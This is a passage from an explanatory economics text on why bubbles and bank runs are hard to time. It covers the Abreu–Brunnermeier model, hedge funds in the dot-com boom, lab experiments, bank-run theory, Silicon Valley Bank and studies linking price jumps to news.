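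The theory allows two kinds of crash. If investors notice slowly enough, or the optimists can absorb enough, the informed investors never sell in sufficient numbers, and the bubble reaches its maximum size and bursts for outside reasons. Otherwise their selling bursts it earlier, when the overpriced share of the price reaches

β* = (g − r) × (1 − e^(−ληκ)) / λ

where λ is the yearly rate at which overpricing is likely to begin. The product ηκ is the time it takes for enough investors to notice.

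### A worked example

In this example, the price grows 20 percentage points a year faster than a safe investment, while the fundamental value grows only at the safe rate once overpricing begins. λ is 0.1, and awareness of the overpricing takes six years to spread. The bubble bursts when half of the informed investors have sold, and overpricing can't exceed 60 percent of the price.

The product ληκ is then 0.1 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the formula gives β* = 0.52. The bubble bursts about 3.7 years after it began, when overpricing makes up 52 percent of the price. Each informed investor waits almost eight months after noticing the bubble before selling.

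An investor who has just noticed the overpricing knows that it began within the last six years. She can narrow that to the last 3.7 years, because an older bubble would already have burst. The bubble could still be at any stage, from just beginning to about to collapse. She estimates that, if it hasn't already burst, it has about a 2.7 percent chance of bursting in a given month. A crash would cost her 52 percent, so her expected loss is 1.4 percent a month. She stays in because she gains 1.7 percent a month. After eight months, the monthly chance of a crash has risen to 3.2 percent and her expected loss equals her gain, so she sells.

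When the bubble bursts, 61 percent of the informed investors know about it. That includes the 50 percent who have sold and the 11 percent who are still waiting to sell.

Backward induction still brings the crash forward in this example, but by less at each step. If nobody sold, the bubble would last 4.6 years, until it reached its maximum. Investors who expect this sell about a year after noticing the bubble, which brings the crash forward to 4.0 years. If they expect a crash at 4.0 years, they sell sooner, which moves it to 3.8 years, and repeating the reasoning moves it to 3.7. The steps shrink because a younger bubble is also smaller, so investors lose less if they are caught in the crash.

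In the standard argument, backward induction starts from an end date that everyone knows, and that everyone knows the others know. The informed investors have no such date. In the example, it takes three years for half of them to know about the bubble and six years for half of them to know that half of them know, and the bubble bursts long before those six years are up.

The results are sensitive to how fast awareness spreads. The table keeps all the other assumptions fixed.

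| Years for awareness to spread | Wait between noticing and selling | Bubble lasts | Overpricing at the end | What bursts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months | 2.3 years | 36 percent | Informed investors' selling |
| 6 | 8 months | 3.7 years | 52 percent | Informed investors' selling |
| 8 | 12 months | 4.6 years | 60 percent | Outside causes |

### Why trivial news can start a crash

Informed investors could burst the bubble much earlier if an event prompted them all to sell at once. A date that everyone can foresee, such as a Friday the 13th, would not work because each investor would want to sell just before it. An unexpected headline can trigger the sales, even if it has no bearing on the shares' value, as long as each investor believes that the others will treat it as a signal to sell.

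Suppose that, two years into the bubble in the example, everyone who has noticed it sells on the same headline. Only a third of the informed investors have noticed by then, so the price holds. The sellers have now learned that the bubble is less than three years old, and they buy their shares back. The failed attack makes the bubble stronger for a while, because nobody expects another wave of selling soon. The same headline a little over a year later would end it. (The possibility of such headlines also makes investors sell somewhat sooner, which this sketch ignores.)

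A sudden fall in the price can also serve as a signal to sell. Selling after a fall is risky, because anyone who sells has to pay more to get back in if the price rebounds. So the only investors who sell are those who have known about the bubble the longest. If there are enough of them, the dip turns into a crash. Otherwise the market recovers, and even investors who had sold earlier buy back in.

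This could explain why large crashes sometimes follow small news, but it doesn't help much to predict them. There is also an equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone) in which everyone ignores all such signals. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that traders' choice of signals depends partly on fashion. In the 1980s American share prices reacted strongly to trade figures. By the late 1990s traders ignored those figures and listened to Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve.

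### Hedge funds in the technology boom

Hedge funds are probably the real investors most like the informed investors in the theory. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) uses quarterly reports to the American securities regulator to reconstruct the shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. The paper focuses on the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest share prices relative to sales. Those shares quadrupled in about two years, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of 2000.

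When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, these shares made up 31 percent of the hedge funds' holdings, compared with 21 percent of the whole market. The funds had bought most heavily in the third quarter of 1999, raising the proportion from 16 to 29 percent just before the shares almost doubled again.

The reports leave out short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, so Brunnermeier and Nagel estimated the funds' overall exposure from their monthly returns. They found that the funds were not offsetting their technology shares with short positions. Only funds that specialised in short selling bet against the sector, mostly after July 1999, and they managed about 0.3 percent of all hedge fund money.

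The managers' trades suggest that they knew there was a bubble. They tended to sell each technology share before it collapsed. On average, they owned 0.54 percent of a company one quarter before its price peaked and 0.40 percent by the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5 percent a quarter, while their other holdings did no better than average. But the outperformance is based on 12 quarters and is only marginally significant, and a manager can be good at choosing technology shares without believing that the whole sector is overpriced.

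The evidence also fits a different theory, a 1990 model by Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann. In it, informed investors buy on good news and deliberately push the price too high, because they expect people who chase rising prices to buy the shares from them later. In both theories informed investors profit from holding overpriced shares, so the hedge fund data can't distinguish between them. The data are evidence against the idea that skilled investors always trade against a bubble. They also support the assumption that no investor could burst the bubble alone, since the largest funds rarely had more than $20 billion and the Nasdaq was worth over $5 trillion.

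In early 1999 Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, bet too soon that internet shares would collapse. In the third quarter the Soros firm raised its technology holdings from under 20 percent to about 60 percent of its share portfolio. The fund did well until March 2000, then lost heavily, and Druckenmiller resigned in April. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. Isaac Newton made a similar mistake in 1720, when he sold his South Sea shares at a profit of £3,500, bought again and lost £20,000.

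Julian Robertson of Tiger Management thought technology shares were overpriced. He refused to buy them and had sold almost all he owned by the end of 1999. His clients lost patience. In October 1999 Tiger raised the notice period for withdrawals from three months to six, but its Jaguar fund still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he would close the fund, just as technology shares began to fall.

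As Robertson's case suggests, a manager who sells early gives up gains and may also lose clients, a risk that the simple selling rule leaves out. Suppose that in the worked example the threat of withdrawals matters as much to managers as losing another 5 percentage points of return a year. They then wait so long that their selling never bursts the bubble, which grows until it reaches its 60 percent limit.

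Betting against the bubble costs even more. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. In the meantime she may have to pay the lender a fee and tie up money as security, and the lender can demand the shares back. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) shows that such costs delay the correction even when the overpricing isn't growing, because nobody wants to pay them for long while waiting for others to act. The paper's example is Priceline, a travel website worth $30 billion in April 1999, more than all the major American airlines together. But the cost of short selling can't explain why hedge funds owned so many technology shares, since they could have avoided owning them without paying any fees.

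### Timing games in the laboratory

In a real market nobody can be sure what a share is worth or when each investor noticed it was overpriced, but experimenters can set both. In *Clock Games*, Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008) turned the theory into a computer game and paid 192 Berkeley students to play it over 16 sessions.

Each market had six traders who owned one share each. The price rose by 2 percent each period, and a period lasted about half a second. In each period, the share's true value had a 1 percent chance of ceasing to grow. After it stopped, each trader received a message, at a random time, that the price was too high. The first three traders to sell got the current price, and the other three got only the true value. In the standard version, all the messages arrived within 90 periods, and in a second version within 50. A third version kept the 90-period limit but let traders see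 when someone sold.

The table compares the theory's predictions with the average results from the last 25 of 45 rounds, after the students had had time to learn.

| Periods | Messages over 90 periods | Messages over 50 periods | Messages over 90 periods, sales visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the bubble, predicted | 62 | 26 | 28 |
| Length of the bubble, observed | 43 | 26 | 32 |
| Gap between second and third sale, predicted | 13 | 7 | 1 |
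| Gap between second and third sale, observed | 15 | 9 | 2 |

The students waited after they learned that the price was too high, and they waited longer when the messages were more spread out. When they could see one another's sales, the first sale set off a rush of others. But when the messages were spread over 90 periods and sales were hidden, those who managed to sell had waited only 7 to 12 periods, compared with the 23 that the theory predicted. This shortfall is partly because the game ended before the most patient traders had sold. In over a tenth of these rounds, no bubble formed because three traders sold before the price had passed the true value.

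*Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, a later study, also found shorter waits than predicted. Players waited even less when they decided during the game than when they committed to a selling time in advance. A model in which players become more anxious after the message arrives reproduced this pattern. Real investors may therefore ride bubbles for less time than the theory implies, at least if they have no clients pressing them to stay invested.

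The theory predicts no bubble if everyone learns of the overpricing at the same moment. But in another experiment, described in *Symmetric Information Bubbles* (Asako, Funaki and colleagues, 2017), traders in that situation held on for longer than those who learned at different times. *(A)symmetric Information Bubbles*, a version of the study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reports that once traders had more practice, the bubbles disappeared when they all learned at once but stayed about the same size when they learned at different times. So the theory seems to describe experienced traders better than beginners, who may hold on because they haven't worked out what the others will do.

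In *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget (2012) tested backward induction more directly, with an asset everyone knew was worthless. Three traders could buy it in turn, each at ten times the previous price. Each put in 1 euro, and the experimenters supplied the rest. A trader who bought and resold got 10 euros, one who bought and couldn't resell got nothing, and one who refused to buy kept the euro. The 234 players, business students in Toulouse, didn't know their place in the order, though the price gave them a clue.

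Three versions of the game had a maximum price. A trader offered that price knew she was last and should have refused, and by backward induction everyone before her should have refused too. The fourth version had no maximum, so nobody could be sure of being last, and buying could be rational. At a price of 100, the chance of being last was 4 in 7. If the next trader was sure to buy, buying earned 10 euros with probability 3/7, an average of about 4.30 euros, compared with 1 euro for refusing.

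Bubbles formed in every version of the game, and players were more willing to buy the further the price was below the maximum. Moinas and Pouget explain this mainly by small errors that add up. Suppose that slightly more than one player in ten would buy at the maximum price by mistake. A player who knows she is second to last then expects to make money by buying, since success pays ten times her stake. The player before her has an even better chance of reselling. Backward induction therefore fails if people have even modest doubts about one another's judgement. Executive MBA students also speculated, so business experience didn't prevent it.

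These games were small and played for low stakes, with prices that rose by a fixed rule. They show that people do wait and speculate as the theories describe, but we can't use them to predict how long a real bubble would last.

### Two objections

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, the price rises smoothly until enough investors have sold. In a real market, heavy selling would slow the rise, and other investors would notice. If the price responded to selling in a fixed way, they could work out when the bubble began, which would remove the uncertainty that keeps it going. Abreu and Brunnermeier accept this but believe their main results would hold if prices also moved for other reasons. In an extension of their 2002 model, a wave of selling can cause a partial fall in price. Investors can't tell whether informed sellers or a passing change of mood caused it, and some of them buy.

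The objection is still serious, because Brunnermeier and Morgan show that the predicted wait shrinks to nothing if every sale is visible and there are very many traders. Sales in real markets are only partly visible. Prices and trading volumes are public, but the sellers' names usually aren't, and in the years Brunnermeier and Nagel studied, hedge funds' holdings became public at least 45 days after the end of each quarter.

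The model also assumes that some over-optimistic buyers expect the price to grow quickly for ever, and it doesn't explain why. The informed investors' profits come from these buyers. Psychologists and economists have documented plenty of overconfidence and trend-chasing, so the assumption is plausible. But much of the overpricing comes from this assumption, and the model mainly explains why nobody corrects the overpricing.

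Some economists explain overpricing by disagreement alone, an idea that Michael Harrison and David Kreps published in 1978. Lecture slides by Brunnermeier give a simple example. Two investors both think a share is worth 50 if they keep it. They agree that next year's news is equally likely to be good or bad, but they will interpret it differently. After good news, the first would value the share at 90 and the second at 75. After bad news, the first would value it at 10 and the second at 25. If nobody can sell short, the more optimistic investor sets the price, which will be either 90 or 25. Those prices average 57.50, so both investors would pay that much today, expecting to sell if the other values the share more next year.

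Neither theory gives investors a practical way to predict when a crash will come. To use Abreu and Brunnermeier's formula, they would have to know how fast awareness was spreading and how much selling the optimists could absorb, and nobody can observe either. In the worked example, if awareness takes four years to spread instead of six, the crash comes well over a year earlier.

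## Why lenders and depositors run without warning

A bank depositor who is slow to withdraw can lose nearly everything, because a bank pays withdrawals in full, in the order people ask, until its money runs out. An investor who holds an overpriced share for too long loses part of its price, so depositors have even more reason than shareholders to watch one another. Most theories of runs start from Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model, in which a sound bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to.

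### A sound bank that can fail

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, explains the model with a bank that takes $1 from each of 100 depositors. The bank invests in projects that pay $2 per dollar after, say, two years, but return just the original dollar if the bank ends them after one. A quarter of the depositors will need their money after a year, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

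The bank offers each depositor $1.28 after one year or $1.813 after two. Depositors receive slightly less on average than they would by investing alone ($1.68 instead of $1.75), but they get more if they need the money early. If only the 25 who need cash withdraw, the bank ends $32 of projects to pay them. The remaining $68 grows to $136, which is enough to pay the other 75 depositors $1.813 each.

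But if everyone asks for $1.28 after a year, the bank can pay only 78 people. The table shows what a depositor gets by waiting, depending on how many others withdraw early.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment to each who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | Nothing |

A depositor who expects fewer than 56.25 percent of depositors to withdraw should wait, and one who expects more should take her $1.28 now. Expectations of calm or of a run are therefore self-fulfilling, even though the bank's accounts are the same in either case and it has made no bad loans.

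Depositors go from calm to panic only when nearly all of them see the same thing and know that the others see it too. A newspaper story can start a run even if many readers know it is false, much as a headline can prompt investors to sell an overpriced share at the same time. For the same reason, Diamond suggests that a bank should have a large lobby, so that passers-by don't see a queue in the street.

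If the bank could convince everyone that it would stop paying after 25 withdrawals, those who waited would be sure of their $1.81 and no run would start. Deposit insurance has the same effect, and it also works when the bank can't tell how many people really need cash. But the model doesn't give the probability of a run, so forecasters can't learn from it what to measure.

### A threshold for panic

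In 1998, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin found a way round this in a model of speculators deciding whether to attack a currency. Goldstein and Pauzner extended the idea to banks in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, which assumes that each depositor has a slightly different private estimate of how good the bank's investments are.

If the investments are bad enough, everyone withdraws whatever the others do, and if they are good enough, nobody does. A depositor whose estimate of their quality is just above the range where everyone withdraws knows that some others probably have estimates inside it and will run, so she runs too. That gives people with slightly higher estimates a reason to run, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from the range where nobody withdraws. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold, and a run happens only when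 the quality of the investments is below it.

A simplified example shows where the threshold might lie. Suppose a financial firm can repay a share θ of its short-term lenders at once, and fails if a larger share leaves. A lender who stays earns 1 cent per dollar if the firm survives and loses 10 cents per dollar if it fails. A lender who leaves gets her money back. Each lender's estimate of θ is off by up to one percentage point.

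A lender right on the borderline between staying and leaving can't tell whether her estimate is higher or lower than other people's. Any share of lenders leaving, from none to all, seems equally likely to her, so she puts the firm's chance of survival at θ. She is indifferent when

θ × 1 = (1 − θ) × 10

which gives θ = 10/11, or about 91 percent. If lenders earned 5 cents by staying, the threshold would be only 67 percent. People who lend overnight for a tiny amount of interest have very little reason to stay, and will abandon a firm that could repay most of them on the spot.

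| Share of lenders the firm could repay at once | Share who leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0 percent | Survives |
| 93 percent | 0 percent | Survives |
| 92 percent | 36 percent | Survives |
| 91 percent | 86 percent | Survives |
| 90 percent | 100 percent | Fails |

Withdrawals give hardly any warning here. Nobody leaves as the firm weakens from 100 to 93 percent, and everybody has left by 90. Suppose an outside analyst can estimate θ only to within five points either way, with every value in that range equally likely. If her estimate is 96 percent, she can rule out a run. If it is 92 percent, the chance of a run is 39 percent, and if it is 90 percent, the chance is 59 percent. The threshold makes runs predictable in principle, but her forecasts are little better than chance near the threshold, where they would be most useful.

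These runs are still panics, because a firm at 90 percent would have survived if its lenders had stayed. Goldstein and Pauzner see this as a way to reconcile the view that runs follow bad economic news with the seemingly contradictory view that they bring down banks that didn't have to fail. In their model, promising more to people who withdraw early makes a bank more useful to people who need cash, but it also raises the bank's threshold, so it suffers runs more often.

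The single threshold depends on people relying mainly on private opinions. In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning add a financial market whose price reveals some of people's private information. Everyone sees this price, so it can coordinate them much like Diamond's newspaper story, and several outcomes may become possible again. Most large borrowers have traded shares or bonds, so real runs probably keep some of the original model's ambiguity.

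### Debt that nobody checks

Lenders in these models monitor the borrower, but Gary Gorton, Bengt Holmström, Tri Vi Dang and Guillermo Ordoñez start from the observation that people treat the safest kinds of debt as money and don't examine them. They argue that such debt is supposed to work this way. If a bond is almost certain to pay in full, a buyer gains little by investigating it and needn't worry that the seller has.

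Suppose a bond pays $100 unless the loans behind it fail, in which case it pays $50. Finding out whether they will fail costs $1. If the chance of failure is 1 percent, the bond is worth $99.50, and checking would save a buyer $49.50 one time in a hundred, or about 50 cents on average. That is less than the cost of checking, so nobody checks. Now some bad news raises the chance of failure to 4 percent. The bond's value falls only to $98, but checking now saves $1.92 on average, which is more than it costs. Buyers who can't check have to fear that better-informed sellers are selling them the bad bonds, and they may refuse to buy.

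Lenders can avoid checking by lending less against each bond. In a *repo* (short for repurchase agreement), a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back at a slightly higher price, often the next day. This is in effect a loan with the security as collateral. The *haircut* is the gap between the collateral's value and the loan. In the example, with a 4 percent chance of failure, a lender who advances no more than $75 has no reason to check, because she can lose at most $25, which makes her expected loss at most $1. At a 10 percent chance of failure, the limit drops to $60. A firm that had borrowed the full $99.50 against each of its bonds would have to find $24.50 per bond after the first piece of news, although each bond had lost only $1.50 in value.

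Gorton and Andrew Metrick found that haircuts rose this way during the crisis. In their data from one dealer, the average haircut on repackaged loans rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008. The effect was like depositors withdrawing almost half of the money that financed these securities. The trouble also spread to bonds with no apparent connection to subprime mortgages.

Their figures cover only part of the repo market. In another large part, where a clearing bank handles the collateral for both sides, Adam Copeland, Antoine Martin and Michael Walker found that haircuts barely changed. Instead, lenders there abruptly cut off Lehman Brothers in its last days. Either way, the borrower had almost no time to replace the money.

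In Gorton and Ordoñez's version, as long as nobody checks collateral, firms with poor collateral can borrow as easily as firms with good collateral, which helps to fuel a boom. But people gradually lose track of which collateral is good, so the same bad news does more damage after a long boom than after a short one. This fits the evidence that crises follow credit booms, though Sufi and Taylor class such news among the random shocks. This loss of information also makes a crisis harder to forecast, because nobody has been collecting the information needed to judge how close the market is to freezing.

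### How little calm reveals

A quiet market may mean that lenders could cope with bad news, or only that there hasn't been any. Two political scientists, Gandrud and Pepinsky (2015), developed this point into an argument about forecasting in *Predicting Self-Fulfilling Financial Crises*. In their model, investors know their own tolerance for risk but not one another's. A crisis occurs when they all sell, even though each would rather hold if the others held. The result, as Pepinsky puts it in *Another Reason why Predicting Financial Crises is Hard*, is that the better conditions are now, the less we know about the likelihood of a crisis later.

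For example, lenders might be equally likely to be steady or nervous, with nervous ones running in four out of five bad months but never in good ones. The chance that they are steady is still 50 percent after a good month without a run, but rises to 83 percent after a bad month without one. Pepinsky concludes that regulators should use tools such as stress tests to find out how well market participants could withstand a shock.

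He reports that the prediction held in a new dataset that Gandrud had collected with Mark Hallerberg. This was probably an early version of the index in Gandrud and Hallerberg's *The Measurement of Real-Time Perceptions of Financial Stress* (2017). They used a computer to compare the wording of monthly reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, and scored financial stress in 186 countries from 2003 to 2011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

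The stress score for the United States was at its lowest, 0.13, in April 2006, around the time house prices peaked. It had reached 0.41 a year later and 0.50 in May 2008, when the report described a growing belief in the markets that the worst was over. It was 0.62 in the September 2008 report, which came out before Lehman failed.

However, nine years of data with one worldwide crisis can't establish a general rule. The United States was also in the household red zone in 2006, so debts and house prices gave good reason to worry despite the calm. Low stress is a poor guide to whether a crisis is coming, but other indicators may still help predict one.

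### Silicon Valley Bank

The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, the fastest on record at a large bank up to that time, shows both the bank's weakness and its depositors' panic. The bank served technology companies and their investors, and its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. After the stock market closed on Wednesday 8 March, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise capital.

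Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on Thursday, according to the Federal Reserve, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. The two amounts together equaled about two-thirds of the bank's total assets in 2021. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday, less than 48 hours after the announcement.

Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used records of payments between banks to look for other runs in March 2023. They found 22, but only two of those banks failed. A fairly small number of large depositors caused most of the outflows. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's research blog, shows that the unusual outflows came on two days, 10 and 13 March, and had stopped by the 14th.

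The banks that suffered runs tended to have weak balance sheets, but many equally weak banks had no run. Those with runs were also disproportionately publicly traded. Cipriani and colleagues take this as evidence of coordination, since all depositors can see a falling share price. Someone who had studied the accounts in February could have listed the vulnerable banks, but the list would have included many that had no run, and it wouldn't have shown when the runs would happen.

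### Panic or insolvency

Many economists think the theory of runs overstates the role of panic. In their view, banks fail because they have lost money, and the run is usually just the last stage. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simple bank. To add our own numbers, suppose the bank has $10 in cash and $90 in loans, and owes depositors $90. If its loans lose more than 11 percent of their value, it is insolvent and can't repay its depositors, whether or not they run. If closing the bank would destroy another tenth of the loans' value, a run could make it fail after loan losses of between about 1 and 11 percent. The panic itself causes the failure only in that range.

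To find out how many failed banks were in that range, the same researchers compiled records of 5,120 American bank failures between 1863 and 2024. Before deposit insurance, runs were common, and the average failing bank lost 14 percent of its deposits just before it closed. But the receivers who sold the banks' assets recovered only 75 cents for each dollar owed, and 72 cents where there had been a run. Most of these banks therefore seem to have been insolvent already.

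The share of failures that were runs on solvent banks depends on how much value the closures themselves destroyed, which nobody can observe. It is 8 percent if they destroyed none and 22 percent if they destroyed a fifth of the banks' value. Bank examiners at the time blamed runs for fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures.

Correia and colleagues searched old newspapers and found over 4,000 bank runs between 1863 and 1934. Some were on healthy banks, which rarely failed. These banks often borrowed from other banks or displayed truckloads of cash, and when that wasn't enough, they suspended withdrawals while examiners checked their books. Banks could often tell which other banks were in trouble. In the German crisis of 1931, most banks lost ordinary deposits, but fellow banks withdrew their money almost exclusively from banks that later failed.

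Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong reach a similar conclusion from their data on 46 countries. Bank shares had usually fallen a long way before a panic began, so the losses came first. Stopping a run is also not enough to prevent the damage, because they found "quiet" crises in which banks had large losses without a run, and credit and output still contracted severely.

Bank failures can often be predicted, as we would expect if losses cause most of them. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) shows that simple measures from published accounts, such as falling capital and growing reliance on expensive funding, are good at identifying the banks that will fail. Failing banks were already visibly weaker five years before they closed, even when a run forced the closure.

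But a warning five years ahead doesn't show when a bank will fail, and the long delay suggests that many depositors were slow to react, or "sleepy", as Correia and colleagues call them. A bank with enough sleepy depositors can be insolvent for years without a run, and its accounts don't show when they will react. The case that insolvency caused the failures is also weaker for the 1930s. More banks failed at the height of the Depression than their earlier accounts would have predicted, perhaps because of falling asset prices and failures elsewhere. Low recoveries are harder to interpret in those years, since the panic may have caused some of the losses.

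The Greek debt crisis of 2014 and 2015 gives a rough idea of how the two causes combine. Nikolaos Artavanis and co-authors used records of individual depositors to estimate that worsening fundamentals drove two-thirds of withdrawals, and that the rest came from people reacting to what they expected other depositors to do.

How predictable a failure is probably depends on who lent the money. Most of the evidence for predictable failures comes from ordinary banks, whose depositors were often inattentive. Most of the runs of 2007 and 2008 hit investment banks, money market funds and the repo market, where professional lenders could refuse to renew a loan the next morning. The losses they feared were real, but unlike inattentive depositors, they would not have left their money with an insolvent borrower for five years.

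## What set off past crashes

In theories of bubbles and runs, almost any signal can start a crash if enough people react to it together. If these theories are right, people who look for the cause of a crash afterwards should often find news that seems too minor to explain the damage, or no news at all. If crashes are instead sensible responses to bad news, that news should be easy to find, at least in hindsight.

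### Large price moves and the news

*What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1988) is the best-known attempt to check whether news explains large market moves. It lists the 50 largest daily moves in American share prices since 1946, with the reasons the New York Times gave at the time. Some of the reasons are convincing. Shares fell 6.6 percent on the first trading day after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, and 5.4 percent when the Korean War broke out. But they also fell 6.7 percent on 3 September 1946, when the newspaper found "no basic reason for the assault on prices". For the largest fall, 20.5 percent on Monday 19 October 1987, the newspaper cited worries about the dollar and the trade deficit, though these were not new.

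The three economists also started from news and checked how prices responded. They picked 49 major events between 1941 and 1987, such as wars, elections and changes of economic policy. Each had been the newspaper's lead story, and its business section had reported an effect on the market. Shares moved by 1.46 percent on average on those days, compared with 0.56 percent on all days. Even after the attack on Pearl Harbor, shares fell only 4.4 percent on the first day of trading. Surprises in economic data such as industrial production and inflation could hardly explain more than a third of the variation in returns.

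Later researchers have had far more data, and their results look contradictory at first. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) used trained readers to go through next-day newspaper reports on every large daily move in the American market since 1900. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (He, 2026) used a language model to read the headlines from the 15 minutes in which the market jumped. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2021) and *Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024) studied individual shares and looked for company news within a few minutes of each jump.

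| Study | Price moves | Share linked to news |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 1,179 daily moves of at least 2.5 percent in the US market, 1900 to 2023 | 83 percent |
| He | Sudden moves of over 0.5 percent in the US market, 1997 to 2020 | Over 95 percent |
| Aubrun and colleagues | 37,452 one-minute jumps in 301 US shares, 2015 to 2022 | 4.3 percent |
| Marcaccioli and colleagues | 106,680 clusters of jumps in 300 US shares, 2015 to 2019 | 1 percent |

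Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. A single share can jump because of one large order, which no newspaper would report. Marcaccioli and colleagues also left out market-wide events, and they note that most major company news comes out when the market is closed. News feeds also miss things. At 2:13 p.m. on 24 September 2019, 248 of the shares in the Aubrun study jumped when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump, but the study's method of labelling news could not link the jumps to her announcement.

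The high figures have the opposite problem, because it is easy to find a reason once you know what happened. He told the model which way the market had moved and by how much, then asked it to pick the likely cause from what could be hundreds of headlines, or answer that there was none. It attributed a third of the jumps to spillovers from foreign markets, which is only a partial explanation because it leaves open what moved those markets. Still, about 68 percent of the jumps that it attributed to economic data coincided with a scheduled release of such data, so many of its explanations are probably right.

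Journalists also find reasons easily. Baker and colleagues report that newspapers gave an explanation the next day for about 90 percent of the large moves between 1945 and 2019, and for 57 percent of a small sample of ordinary days. An explanation was therefore only about 1.6 times as common after a large move as after an ordinary day.

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, measured how much hindsight helps a language model. They removed the part of each share's daily movement that came from the market and the industry, and tested how much of the rest a model could explain from the day's news. The better of their two main models explained 0.82 percent. When it was also given the price move and asked to explain it, the figure rose to 15.8 percent, presumably because its explanations now contained information about the move itself. The moves it could explain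 were no more likely to last than the others. By contrast, an older study, *Which News Moves Stock Prices?* (Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, 2013), found that extreme moves tended to continue if there was identifiable news about the company and to reverse if there wasn't.

News clearly moves markets sometimes. Baker and colleagues show that American shares jumped more than 3 percent after a surprise cut in interest rates. They also find that the proportion of jumps with no explanation has fallen from about 35 percent to 10 percent over the past 90 years. But they leave open whether the news justifies the size of the moves, which is harder to answer for a crash than whether news set it off.

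### What investors said about October 1987

To find out what set off the 1987 crash, Robert Shiller sent questionnaires to about 3,000 American investors that same week, and 605 individuals and 284 institutions replied. He listed news stories from the preceding days and asked how important each had seemed. The investors rated the fall in prices itself most important. About two-thirds also said investor psychology explained the crash better than fundamentals such as profits or interest rates.

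Shiller, Konya and Tsutsui later asked Japanese institutions similar questions for *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash*. The institutions too had mainly been thinking about the fall in American prices, and American news had mattered more to them than Japanese news.

These answers fit the idea that a fall in prices can serve as the signal to sell. They are weaker evidence of what started the fall, since the first sellers had no fall to react to. Fewer than a third of the Americans replied, and people don't always know why they acted. Some of the heaviest sellers in 1987 were following mechanical rules, which a survey of opinions would largely miss.

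Cutler and colleagues noticed that most shares did not change hands during the crash. They suggest that many investors take the market price as the best estimate of what a share is worth instead of making their own. If so, the few who trade can move the price a long way, because hardly anyone has an independent opinion that would lead them to buy.

### The triggers of 1929, 2000 and 2007

For the most famous crashes, historians have had decades to search for a trigger. The table takes one leading candidate for each.

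| Crash | Proposed trigger | Direct size | Later loss | Do historians agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | The British financier Clarence Hatry's companies collapsed on 20 September after a fraud | Tens of millions of pounds at most | The Dow Jones index fell 89 percent by July 1932 | No. Others blame higher interest rates or a ruling against an electricity company in Boston |
| 2000 | Barron's magazine warned on 20 March that internet companies were running out of cash | 51 of 207 companies had less than a year's cash | The Nasdaq fell 78 percent by October 2002 | No. Others blame interest rates, the Microsoft antitrust case or sales by early investors |
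| 2007 | The French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds on 9 August | About €1.6 billion | American shares fell 57 percent between October 2007 and March 2009 | Largely, as the start of the panic among lenders, though not as its cause |

None of these events coincided with the peak in share prices. The Dow peaked on 3 September 1929, over two weeks before Hatry's collapse, and the Nasdaq peaked ten days before the Barron's article. In 2007 American shares kept rising for two months after the French funds closed. The 2007 case is the most convincing because the freeze affected the market where the trouble was. Banks became reluctant to lend to one another the same day, and central banks had to supply emergency cash.

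Some historians trace crashes to much earlier events. In a talk summarised in CFA Institute's *The Makings of a Financial Crisis* (2017), Robert Bruner of the University of Virginia traced the 2008 crisis to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the 1929 crash to the Mississippi flood of 1927, and the panic of 1907 to the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. Timing alone is weak evidence for these links, because almost every crash has a disaster in the two years before it. The case for the earthquake is reasonable, since British insurers had to send gold to California to pay claims, and the Bank of England raised interest rates to stop the outflow. The case for Katrina is weaker, because house prices fell across much of the United States and many of the worst defaults were in states that the storm never touched.

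Such lists are also selective, because historians only study the failures and warnings that came shortly before a crash. Companies the size of Hatry's fail fairly often, and magazines frequently warn that shares are too expensive. To judge how dangerous such events are, we would also need to count the ones that weren't followed by a crash.

### Two shocks that faded

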